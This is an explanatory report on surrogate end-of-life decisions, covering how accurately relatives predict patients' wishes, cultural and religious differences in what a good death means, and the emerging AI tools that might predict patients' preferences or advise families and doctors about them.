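# Aligning Clinical AI Advisors with Culturally Specific End-of-Life Values

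## Deciding for a patient who can no longer decide

Surrogate decision-making means making medical choices for a patient who cannot make them. Near the end of life, the choice is often whether to start, continue or stop a treatment that postpones death. The patient's relatives usually decide, working with doctors who may never have met the patient before. Researchers and companies now propose using artificial intelligence (AI) to predict what the patient would have wanted or to advise the people deciding.

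Such a patient has lost what doctors call decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical choice. Because capacity is specific to each choice, a confused woman may be unable to weigh the risks of an operation but still know which of her children she trusts to speak for her. Capacity can also come and go with fever or sedation. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity* (2022), therefore tells doctors to involve impaired patients in their own care as far as possible, even when the patient has already named someone else to decide.

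A surrogate is the person who decides for a patient who no longer can. Some patients choose their surrogate in advance. For the rest, the law in many places designates one, typically the spouse and then the adult children, but this does little to settle a disagreement between two adult children. *Court-appointed medical guardian study reveals role in care*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, reports that Michigan and some other US states have no automatic rule, and that researchers there urge adults to name a decision-maker in writing.

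The treatments in dispute, called life-sustaining treatments, include ventilation (a machine breathes for the patient), resuscitation after the heart stops, dialysis and tube feeding. A ventilator may help someone survive a bad week of pneumonia and return home, or it may keep a person alive for months with little prospect of waking. People who say they want "no machines" often don't say which of these situations they mean.

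An advance directive is meant to settle such things beforehand. It is a record, made while the person still has capacity, of the treatments they would want or of who should decide for them. Most people never make one. Those who do often find, or rather their families find, that it does not cover the situation that has actually come up, as Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) note in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

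### Two standards for choosing

A surrogate with no directive to follow can use one of two standards from medical ethics. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and best interests means choosing what is best for the patient overall.

Substituted judgment is usually defended on the grounds of respect for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* argues roughly that others can still respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer choose by following the decision she made earlier, or by reconstructing as best they can the one she would have made. The AMA accordingly puts substituted judgment first. It says doctors should help the surrogate work from any recorded preferences, the patient's views about how life should be lived, and her attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The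 best interests standard applies only when nobody knows the patient's values or can reasonably infer them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 instead makes best interests the governing standard, and courts weigh the patient's past wishes and values when working out what those interests are.

The two standards often lead to the same choice, because what a person wanted is decent evidence of what is good for her. But they can conflict, as in philosophers' much-discussed example of Margo, a woman with dementia who plainly enjoys her days. Suppose that years ago she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia. A surrogate who applies substituted judgment will probably refuse the antibiotics, while one who applies best interests will accept them because Margo enjoys her life today.

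The best-interests standard is often no more objective than the other, because the medical facts alone don't settle what is best for the patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that in many of these decisions no single option is medically superior. The choice depends on how the patient would weigh a longer life against a better one. For example, a doctor can estimate the chance that a stroke patient will speak again, but how much that chance matters depends on the patient.

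### Mrs Lin

Mrs Lin, an invented patient, is 78. A severe stroke has left her on a ventilator and unable to make decisions, and she has no advance directive. She once told her doctor, "my son will decide". After a friend's death she told her daughter that she would not want machines. Her son wants treatment to continue, but her daughter wants it to stop.

Each child can claim to be doing what their mother asked. The AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) includes oral statements among advance directives, so under that broad wording Mrs Lin may have left two. One names a decision-maker, and the other refuses a treatment that the decision-maker wants her to have.

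Each child relies on an ambiguous remark. Mrs Lin may have used "machines" to mean only what she had just watched happen to her friend, or to include even a fortnight on a ventilator with a fair chance of going home. "My son will decide" may have meant that he should carry out her wishes, or that he should do what he thought right and she would accept it. It may also have been a polite way to end an uncomfortable conversation. A doctor heard one of the remarks, but the only witness to the other is the daughter, who is a party to the dispute.

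Neither standard settles the family's disagreement. A surrogate applying substituted judgment could stop the ventilator because of what Mrs Lin told her daughter. The same standard could support the son, because Mrs Lin wanted him to decide and might well defer to him if someone could ask her today. Under the best-interests standard, much depends on the prognosis. If her doctors expected her to wake and take some pleasure in her life, that would count heavily for keeping her on the ventilator, and her remark about machines would be one consideration among several.

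Hospitals have a procedure for these disputes. The AMA's opinion on adults who lack capacity advises doctors to consult an ethics committee when people keep disagreeing about who the surrogate is, or when they cannot resolve a disagreement about treatment. The Lins meet both conditions. A committee can get the family into one room and test the reasons each side gives, but it cannot ask Mrs Lin what she wants.

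The case leaves three questions open. What did she want? Who should say what she wanted? If the hospital or the family asks an AI system for help, what should the system do when it can't determine the answers?

### Which AI systems could advise, and which are in use

In this report, a clinical AI advisor is any AI system that predicts a patient's wishes or advises patients, families or clinicians on treatment. The term covers predictors of an incapacitated patient's wishes, general chatbots that families and doctors consult, and tools that help people record their wishes while they still can. Hospitals are also adopting AI that identifies patients who might benefit from palliative care, one of the subjects of the National Academies' October 2026 webinar series *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*. This software affects who gets a conversation about their wishes, but it does not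 advise on what to choose.

**Predictors of wishes.** The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor (PPP), a model that would infer a patient's likely wishes from data on similar people. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, have since proposed a personalised version, the P4, which would use the patient's own words, records or answers. Both would be built for situations like Mrs Lin's, where someone must choose for a patient who cannot speak.

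Neither is in clinical use. Refolo and colleagues reviewed the debate in March 2025 and found sixteen publications arguing for or against AI predictors, half of them commentaries, and no working system in clinical practice. Seven months later, Ahmad (2025) wrote in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that AI surrogates, his term for much the same thing, were not in clinical use because of their ethical and technical limits. In 2026, Earp and colleagues reported that they had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their own, though another group had built a preliminary one with promising early results. No report of a clinical pilot seems to have appeared between then and early December 2026.

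In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which 15 participants trained a prototype AI agent to act as their proxy for decisions about future care. The researchers reported, to their surprise, 86.7% agreement with the agent. This result is encouraging but limited, because the participants could look at the agent's answers and object to them, while a predictor would be most useful for patients who can do neither.

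Families and doctors already use general chatbots, and nobody had to approve a pilot first. These chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any question. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. The figure was 40% among people aged 30 to 49, 32% among those aged 50 to 64, and 17% among those aged 65 and over, so Mrs Lin's children are much more likely than she ever was to ask a chatbot a medical question. None of the eight reasons involved deciding for someone else, though, and the survey can't show how many families have asked a chatbot about a dying parent.

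In the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of US physicians reported using AI in their work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. They mostly use it to summarise medical research and write up care. The company behind OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. These figures show that many doctors could consult an AI system when deciding whether to withdraw a ventilator, but not that they do.

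Chatbots connected to a patient's records are at an earlier stage, at least at the bedside. In *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026) gave 14 parents of children in intensive care ten-minute sessions with a chatbot that could draw on the child's health record. The sessions took place between August and December 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. The aim was to answer parents' questions and prepare for a proper trial.

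Relatives who ask a chatbot about a patient's care will seldom tell it much about what the patient valued, but it will usually answer anyway. A system's default is what it recommends or does when it has no information about the patient's values. A default in a popular chatbot could affect a very large number of families, whereas a doctor with a fixed view about ventilators affects the patients on one ward. Most of these families would have no way of noticing the default.

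**Tools for recording wishes** are used earlier, while the patient can still answer questions, and some are already in commercial use. The US company Koda offers an AI voice agent named Ella, which talks with patients by phone about their goals of care, answers questions and writes their preferences into the medical record. Koda states in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that more than half of the patients who are ready to plan still want a human for the hardest parts, such as decisions about resuscitation or hospice, and that Ella passes those conversations to staff. So far Koda works only in English and Spanish, so patients who would rather discuss dying in another language, such as Mandarin, will need an alternative.

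The best-described research system is ED GOAL-AI, which Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*. They built it for the emergency department because conversations about serious illness tend to happen late or not at all. Only 37% of seriously ill older adults report having had one with a physician, on average 33 days before death. The system runs on Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model that the team trained further on 500 synthetic conversations based on real transcripts. It asks the patient five questions aloud, beginning with what a good day looks like and ending with what would matter most if time became short. It also asks whether the patient has discussed future care with those closest to them. It is not supposed to give diagnoses, prognoses or treatment advice.

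Of 55 older patients, 49 finished the conversation, which took about four and a half minutes on average, and 46 found the system acceptable. Patients rated how well it made them feel heard at 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for their doctors, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. In one conversation the system produced a diagnostic statement, which its designers had tried to prevent, and the conversation had to end. In several early sessions it responded to tearful patients with phrases like "I completely understand", which clinicians learn to avoid. The team traced the technical failures to a fault in how the software stored the conversation and saw no more of them after the first 23 sessions, but the remaining 32 sessions are too few to rule out an error that occurs once in fifty. The participants also all spoke English and 89% were White, so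 the study provides very little evidence about patients from other cultures. Dakuo Wang, who worked on the project, told Northeastern Global News that he expects it to take "another decade or so" for hospitals to see AI's effects (*This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care*, 2026).

There is a case for prioritizing these tools over predictors. Funer and Hempeler argue in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* that following what a patient deliberately set down respects her autonomy better than following even a very accurate prediction. They would still allow predictors some role where a patient has left no guidance. Mrs Lin left some guidance, but it conflicts. If a doctor or a voice agent had asked her in one sitting who should decide and what she thought about ventilators, she could have said which answer took priority. Nobody did, so her children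 now have to work it out from what they remember of her.

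## How well relatives predict what a patient would want

Mrs Lin's son wants the ventilator left on and her daughter wants it off, so at most one of them can be right about what their mother would choose. Studies since at least the early 1990s have usually found that relatives predict a patient's choice correctly about two times in three. Advocates of using AI in these decisions often cite that figure, but it is less informative than it seems.

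### The standard experiment

Researchers test relatives' predictions with patients who can still answer questions, because an unconscious patient can't confirm whether a guess is right. They describe a hypothetical illness to the patient and ask which treatments she would accept. Separately, they give the same description to the person who would decide for her and ask that person to predict her answers. Then they count how often the two sets of answers match.

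One of these scenarios resembles Mrs Lin's case. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) reproduce it in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* A major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator, and after a few months the doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The question is whether she would want the doctor to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

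*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by the same three researchers, pooled the results of 16 such studies. In total, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers to 151 scenarios. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

In these figures, surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted their wishes no better than the next of kin whom the law would have assigned, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences with her did no better than those who hadn't. Doctors usually advise people both to choose a surrogate and to have that discussion. Several studies that Shalowitz and colleagues cite suggest that doctors predict even less accurately than surrogates, so relatives' mistakes are a poor argument for letting the hospital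 decide.

Wendler and his co-authors were not neutral about how well relatives predict patients' wishes, since they were already arguing for a statistical alternative to surrogates in 2007, and Wendler later helped to propose the patient preference predictor. But Spalding (2021) reviewed 25 studies in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making* and also concluded that patients and surrogates agree poorly. She had doubts about the experiments, because their quality varied and their results might not apply to other people and settings. She wanted researchers to use standard scenarios, collect data in more than one way, and study how surrogates reach decisions as well as whether those decisions match the patient's.

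Surrogates' accuracy depends on the scenarios they are given. *Family decision making at end of life*, an earlier review of 51 studies, found that surrogates did better when the scenario was extreme and when they had to pick one answer. Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a crude rule about what most Americans want, using only the scenarios that suited the comparison. Both scored 78%, and the researchers suspected that these scenarios were easier, since many concerned the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation. The 68% average therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions that researchers asked.

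### What 68% is worth

Even with the scenarios fixed, a percentage of correct guesses is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave the same answer.

Suppose that 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, and that their surrogates guess "refuse" at random 70% of the time. Patient and surrogate will both say "refuse" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and both will say "accept" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. So surrogates who know nothing about the individual patient will still agree with her 58% of the time.

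Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means surrogates did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right. With 68% agreement, and 58% expected by chance, kappa is (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.24, which is roughly a quarter of the possible improvement over chance.

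The result depends heavily on the share of patients who refuse. The table assumes that surrogates guess "refuse" exactly as often as patients choose it.

| Patients who refuse | Agreement by chance | Kappa when 68% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 |

In the last row, the surrogates' years of living with the patient have added nothing.

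Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would accept it. If their surrogates guess "refuse" 70 times and are right about 68 patients overall, they have correctly identified 54 of the 70 who would refuse but only 14 of the 30 who would accept, which is less than half. Surrogates who ignored the patients and always guessed "refuse" would do slightly better overall, with 70 correct guesses, but would be wrong about all 30 patients who wanted treatment.

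Kappa also has faults. It tends to fall when nearly everyone gives the same answer, even if surrogates are fairly good at spotting the exceptions. It also counts an unwanted week on a ventilator and an unwanted death as equal mistakes, which few patients would. The 70% in this example is invented, so 0.24 is not an estimate of how well real surrogates do, though some recent studies of real families have found similar kappas.

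### What couples and families get wrong

Newer studies have found a similar average accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 articles in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* and found a median accuracy of 71%, with about half of the studies between 64% and 75%. Accuracy may be much lower for a patient like Mrs Lin. A Canadian study in their review found that surrogates were 71% accurate about severe dementia but only 36% accurate about stroke, and an English one also found 36% for severe stroke with coma. These scores depend partly on how many answers the questionnaire allows, so they are not strictly comparable with the 68%.

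The best recent evidence on couples is *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), which used a Swiss survey from 2019 and 2020 to compare how 667 people aged 50 and over described their partner's wishes with what the partners themselves said. The questions covered three medical treatments and eleven broader matters, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On the eleven broader matters, people matched their partner's exact answer 5.1 times on average, and 8.6 times when answers were grouped only as important or not important. Even by this looser measure, 42% were wrong about whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, and 30% were wrong about dying alone.

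Respondents were most accurate, at 81%, when predicting whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack if doctors thought the partner was unlikely to regain capacity. But almost 95% of the people surveyed would forgo them, so answering "forgo" every time would have scored higher. Part of the gap arises because about a tenth of respondents said they didn't know, which is arguably a better answer than a lucky guess.

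More than 80% of participants felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more, out of three questions, than those who felt they didn't. But confident people were still wrong up to 42% of the time on some questions. Meier and colleagues worry that couples who believe they already know each other's wishes will see no reason to ask. They also point out that some couples may have filled in the forms together, which would make the scores too high.

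In Japan, Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues (2026) compared 218 breast cancer patients with 324 people the patients had named to speak for them, mostly spouses and children. Only the value questions in *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* test substituted judgment, because the relatives had to predict what mattered to the patient. For treatments, the relatives said what they themselves would want for her.

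| | Patients | Relatives | What relatives were giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence in daily life | 88% | 65% | A prediction |
| Not being a burden to family | 74% | 52% | A prediction |
| Living longer | 37% | 52% | A prediction |
| Treatment until satisfied | 30% | 55% | Their own wish |
| Comfort before longer life | 73% | 72% | Their own wish |

The Japanese relatives underrated how much the patients cared about independence and about not burdening their families, and overrated how much they cared about living longer. Clayton and colleagues describe an American study of 228 pairs in which relatives of people with dementia also underrated the concern about being a burden. Perhaps relatives who don't feel burdened have trouble believing that the patient worries about it.

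Patients and their families agreed about independence 69% of the time, almost exactly the figure from the 2006 review, yet the kappa was 0.03. Chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement, because so many patients valued independence and most families supposed that they did. The families knew what people in general want but had almost no idea which patients were the exceptions. Across all 20 questions, kappa was never above 0.32.

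When patient and family disagreed about continuing treatment until satisfied, the family wanted more treatment in 88.5% of cases. That percentage is a little inflated because Hara and colleagues counted a family as wanting treatment if any one member did, but the individual answers in the table lean the same way. The study took place at one hospital. Most of the patients had early-stage cancer, and they typically filled in the questionnaire more than two years after surgery, so they were imagining the end of life rather than facing it.

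Relatives do not always err towards more treatment. In a small American study of 64 pairs, included by Clayton and colleagues, less planning was associated with errors towards too little treatment among Black surrogates and too much among White surrogates. A hospital that corrected every family's predictions for overtreatment would therefore make some families' errors worse.

### Whether talking beforehand helps

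The 2006 finding that prior discussion made no difference is surprising, and later evidence is more mixed. Clayton and colleagues found five articles in which planning was associated with more accurate predictions. In one study of 300 pairs, surrogates had nearly twice the odds of being right if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. In another, with 2,750 couples, people whose spouses had discussed their preferences were less often unsure but no less often wrong. In Hara and colleagues' survey, the median number of disagreements on 20 questions was six for patients and families who had talked and seven for those who hadn't.

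Much probably depends on what counts as a discussion. The Japanese relatives answered one question about whether they had ever talked with the patient about these things. Mrs Lin's daughter could truthfully have said yes because of one remark after a friend's death. Such a remark may make the daughter more certain without making her more accurate.

A tiny experiment in the same review suggests another source of error. All eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia before making their predictions were right, compared with a third of those who heard only a verbal description. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so the size of the effect means very little. But it is plausible that some mismatches arise because the patient and her relative are picturing different illnesses. In that case, talking about values would not be enough, because they would also need to know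 what life with the illness is like.

### Projection

When people don't know what a patient wants, they may assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. Psychologists call this projection.

Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) measured how well relatives predict each other's end-of-life priorities in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. They recruited 90 pairs of relatives (spouses, parents and children, or siblings) at a hospital in Riyadh. Each person sorted 47 statements about dying by priority, including wishes to keep one's sense of humour and to have no tubes in one's body. They then sorted the statements again as they thought their relative would.

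The researchers compared the rankings using correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People's predictions correlated at 0.68 with their own priorities but at only 0.42 with their relative's. Some of that 0.42 arose because relatives often want similar things. After the researchers removed the influence of the predictor's own ranking, the correlation was 0.26, a rough measure of what people knew about their relative in particular. The people making predictions had rated their confidence as surrogates at 3.35 out of 4.

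Projection can't explain every wrong prediction. When the researchers sorted the rankings into types, about a third of the predictions matched neither the predictor's own type nor the relative's. These predictors seem to have thought their relative's views differed from their own, but misjudged what those views were.

Projection sometimes works. If a mother and daughter think alike, the daughter who consults her own feelings will often be right, and if she has little else to go on, her feelings may be the best evidence she has. Projection fails where the two differ, and she may not notice those differences. Age could account for some of them. In the Riyadh study, siblings were the best predictors, with 67% correctly predicting all four of their relative's answers about which outcomes would be worse than death. Parents and children were the worst, at 35%. Married couples were in between, although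 they were the most confident.

A different kind of study suggests that surrogates' own values matter even when they know what the patient wanted. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues gave nearly 6,000 people two short stories about an 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden, severe illness. In one story the patient had dementia, and in the other she or he did not. Participants said whether the surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. They favoured it in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% with it. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026, and they fit an earlier national experiment that Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) described in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*

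Some of the patients in the 2026 stories had an advance directive requesting life-sustaining treatment. Substituted judgment would have meant following the directive whether or not the patient had dementia. Yet participants were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend treatment if the patient had dementia. The directive stated the patient's wishes, so not knowing them can't explain the difference.

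Projection might explain some of it, since people who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Participants may also have considered, without noticing, what was best for a person with dementia instead of what this person had requested. The researchers suggest that some were trying to spare the patient pain, and that others wrongly believed nobody can live well with dementia. The stories left out the patient's chance of survival and the severity of the dementia, so participants had to guess both. Participants were also members of the public reading about strangers, and might have decided differently for their own mothers.

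The researchers advise patients to choose a surrogate who shares their values. This is sensible if projection is hard to stop, because a surrogate who relies on his own wishes is more likely to be right if the patient shares them. For a family already at the bedside it is too late to choose, but a doctor could still ask Mrs Lin's son what he would want for himself. If his answer matches what he says she would want, he may still be right, but the doctor has a reason to ask what she said or did that makes him think so.

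### Patients who change their minds

All these experiments compare the surrogate's prediction with the patient's own answer, which they assume is fixed. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that advance directives depend on the same assumption. It holds for most patients most of the time, but a large minority change their minds.

In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, researchers asked 104 patients whether they preferred care that would prolong their lives or care that would keep them comfortable, and the patients were almost evenly divided. A month later, 81% gave the same answer. Over a follow-up of one to three months, 32% changed their answer at least once. Some switched to life-prolonging care and others to comfort care, so a doctor could not predict the changes by assuming that patients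 want less treatment as they get sicker. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research in which only 70% of end-of-life preferences in general stayed stable.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a systematic review, classifies a preference as unstable if it changes even once during a study. Researchers who question patients every month will therefore tend to report a higher percentage of unstable preferences than researchers who question them twice. Some patients will have reconsidered after a bad month in hospital or a good one at home. Others will never have had a firm view and will have given whichever answer came to mind that day.

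Changing preferences limit how accurate any predictor can be. If 81% of patients would give the same answer today as last month, a surrogate who could reproduce everything the patient said last month would be right about today's wishes 81% of the time. A surrogate who is right about last month's answer 68% of the time would be right about today's about 61% of the time, assuming that the choice is between two options and that her mistakes are unrelated to the patient's changes of mind. This total combines the cases where she was right and the patient has not changed (0.68 × 0.81) with those where she was wrong and the patient has changed (0.32 × 0.19).

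The same arithmetic applies to a model that learns from a patient's old answers, but it probably underestimates relatives. A daughter who visits every week may notice that her mother now talks about being tired instead of getting home, which a form signed three years ago won't record.

Patients' broad aims may be more stable than their choices of treatment. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated six aims in the months after an acute illness. Over 24 weeks, between 68% and 89% rated five of the aims as important, including comfort, independence and staying out of hospital, while between 32% and 43% rated extending life as important. These are group figures, so changes in individual ratings could have cancelled out. Still, they offer some support for designing tools around what patients consider a good day instead of which treatments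 they would accept.

Researchers know less about why people's preferences change. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the measurements in the studies it reviewed concerned particular treatments. Few of the studies included people over 80, who are among the most likely to need a surrogate soon.

### Whose families the evidence describes

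Of the 39 studies that Robinson and colleagues analysed, 34 took place in North America or Europe, three in Asia and two in Australasia. None came from Africa or South America. In the 20 studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were White. The dementia literature is even less geographically diverse. In Clayton and colleagues' review, 27 of the 34 articles came from the United States, and only three came from outside North America and Europe (one each from Hong Kong, Israel and New Zealand).

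Hammami and colleagues argue that poor prediction is not due to culture, because the relatives they studied in Riyadh predicted about as badly as relatives in the West. Their sample gives this little support, because it consisted of hospital employees, outpatients and their companions, all with more than a high school education and with an average age of 35. It was also 53% Christian, in a country where nearly all citizens are Muslim. Together with the Japanese results, the study does show that relatives outside the West also mispredict what patients want. Nobody has asked the same questions in enough countries to tell whether families in some countries predict better than families in others.

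A more basic objection is that this research may be testing the wrong skill. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the standard experiment to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which couples scored points by guessing each other's answers. On this view, researchers took substituted judgment as the gold standard and spent decades checking whether surrogates "get it right", so they learned little about how relatives actually decide. Shalowitz and his colleagues allowed for this possibility in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which called for research into whether relying on surrogates has benefits for patients or families that don't depend on accuracy.

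The objection is strongest where patients expect their relatives to use their own judgment. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that many older people in Korea and Japan expect this. If Mrs Lin meant that her son should do what he thinks right, he could do what she asked without predicting her choice correctly, but his prediction would still count as an error in the experiment.

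Accuracy still matters at that point, because a son who has to weigh his mother's wishes against his own judgment needs to know what her wishes are and how much weight she wanted them to have. Relatives are poor at predicting that weight too. Hammami and colleagues asked people how their family should decide if they were unconscious, with five options ranging from following the patient's wishes alone to doing whatever the family thought best. Relatives predicted the right option 47% of the time, while random guesses in the same proportions would have been right about 27% of the time. When they were wrong, they overestimated how much weight the patient wanted about as often as they underestimated it. Even Mrs Lin's doctor, who heard her say "my son will decide", could not tell which of the five options she had in mind.

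## What counts as a good death, and how much culture explains

A good death consists of several goods: relief from pain, a clear mind, more time, a chosen place, the presence of family, the fulfilment of religious duties, and not being a burden to others. Most people want most of these, but dying patients often can't have them all. Enough morphine to stop the pain may leave a woman too drowsy to recognise her daughter. A few more weeks of life may mean intensive care when she had hoped to die in her own bed. So a relative who predicts what a patient would choose is often predicting which of these goods she would give up. Two patients who give identical answers on a form about what matters to them can still make opposite choices, because only one would give up a clear mind for comfort.

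Culture can influence each of these goods separately. A woman may strictly follow her religion's rules about prayer and burial, yet have views about ventilators that come from watching her husband die on one.

### What patients and doctors value

The best-known attempt to measure these goods is a 1999 US survey, reported in *Factors Considered Important at the End of Life by Patients, Family, Physicians* (Steinhauser, Christakis and colleagues, 2000). In it, 340 seriously ill patients, 332 recently bereaved relatives, 361 doctors and 429 other carers, such as nurses and chaplains, rated 44 features of the end of life. More than 70% of every group agreed that 26 of the features were important. These included freedom from pain, being clean, trusting one's doctor, saying goodbye and naming someone to make decisions. Of the patients, 98% thought the last of these important.

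Patients cared much more than doctors about another eight items, including being mentally aware (important to 92% of patients and 65% of doctors), not being a burden to family (89% and 58%), and being able to help others (88% and 44%). When asked to rank nine goods, patients placed peace with God almost level with freedom from pain, while doctors placed it well below. Doctors also ranked freedom from pain much further above a clear mind than patients did. A doctor who sedates a patient as heavily as he would want for himself may therefore take away awareness she wanted to keep.

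People disagreed about the remaining ten features, both within the groups and between them. These features include several that matter most in a dispute like the Lins'.

| | Patients who agree it is important | Patients who disagree | Patients who do neither | Doctors who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using all available treatments, whatever the chance of recovery | 48% | 31% | 22% | 7% |
| Not being connected to machines | 64% | 16% | 20% | 50% |
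| Controlling the time and place of death | 40% | 24% | 35% | 36% |
| Dying at home | 35% | 12% | 53% | 44% |

The first two rows add up to 112%, so at least 12% of patients must have wanted every available treatment and also no machines. Such a patient may want antibiotics, surgery and another round of chemotherapy and refuse only a ventilator, so the two answers can be consistent even though they look contradictory to a doctor. Mrs Lin could have made her remark about machines and still want nearly every other treatment.

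Patients in Steinhauser and colleagues' study ranked dying at home last of the nine goods. The researchers had expected most people to want it, as the hospice movement tends to assume. Dying at home was also at the bottom of the list in two Thai surveys: *End-of-life care preferences among cancer patients in Southern Thailand* (96 patients) and *General population-based study on preferences towards end-of-life care in Southern Thailand* (1,037 members of the public).

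The American patients all came from veterans' hospitals, 78% were men, and they answered 27 years ago. The split over using all available treatments might be different today, or among women.

### Fighting to the end, and not knowing it is the end

Researchers led by Miyashita interviewed patients, families and clinicians in Japan and built their own measure, the Good Death Inventory, which covers 18 components of a good death. Most Japanese people consider the ten core components important, including comfort, a good relationship with family and not being a burden. The other eight vary in importance from person to person, and include religious comfort, preparing for death, fighting cancer and being unaware of death.

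*Pharmacist perceptions of a "good death" and differences in perception* (Konishi, Isogai and colleagues, 2023) compared pharmacists' answers with those that Miyashita's team collected in 2008 from cancer patients and staff at a university hospital. About 49% of the patients considered it necessary to die without knowing they were dying. About 81% considered it necessary to fight the disease until the last moment, compared with 19% of the hospital's cancer doctors. The patients were attending a radiotherapy clinic, so probably few of them had already stopped fighting the disease.

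That Japanese figure of 49% and the 92% of American patients who wanted to be mentally aware come from different questions, so they don't show that the two cultures want opposite things. A patient can hope to be alert to the end and also hope never to realise that the end has come. The Japanese figure also wouldn't justify a rule for Japanese patients, since a doctor who assumed that they all wanted to be unaware that they were dying would be wrong about half of them. Other Asian patients may differ again. In the Thai cancer survey, 93.8% thought it important to be mentally aware until death.

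In both the American and Japanese surveys, doctors were much less likely than patients to favor treatment to the very end. The gap was 41 percentage points in the American survey and 62 in the Japanese one, while American and Japanese patients differed by 33 points. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but patients may well disagree more with their own doctors than with patients in the other country. Experience with dying could be part of the reason, since Americans in the survey who had never been with someone in the last hour of life were more likely to want all available treatments.

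The Japanese inventory has also been difficult to adapt to other cultures. According to *Translation and psychometric validation of the Persian Care Evaluation Scale-2 short version*, researchers who tested an 18-item version on bereaved Iranian families dropped four items because of how the answers clustered. Total scores from Tehran and Tokyo would therefore not measure quite the same idea of a good death, although this doesn't show that Iranians are indifferent to what the four items describe.

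### Disagreement among Muslims

Religion seems a more promising guide than nationality, because many religions have explicit teachings about death. *The use of palliative care by people of Islamic faith* (AL Shhadat, Wobst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 60 studies published between 1998 and 2022. People mostly rejected euthanasia and assisted suicide in every study that covered either, and they mostly rejected withholding artificial food and fluids in every study that covered it. But people accepted withdrawing other life-sustaining treatments in only half of the studies that covered it, and views on withholding those treatments were mixed.

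According to AL Shhadat and colleagues, Islamic law holds life sacred and forbids euthanasia, but does not require futile treatment. Doctors may withdraw such treatment if it would not meaningfully help the patient survive and if they do not intend to hasten death. Some Muslim societies require at least three doctors to agree. The decision therefore depends largely on whether the treatment is futile, and two equally devout brothers can disagree about that when their father is dying, as can two doctors.

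Religious belief was the most common reason for rejecting euthanasia, assisted suicide or limits on treatment, and appeared in 25 studies. Four studies reported religious reasons for accepting one or more of them, and three found that religion made no significant difference. AL Shhadat and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the terms or known the Islamic rulings on them.

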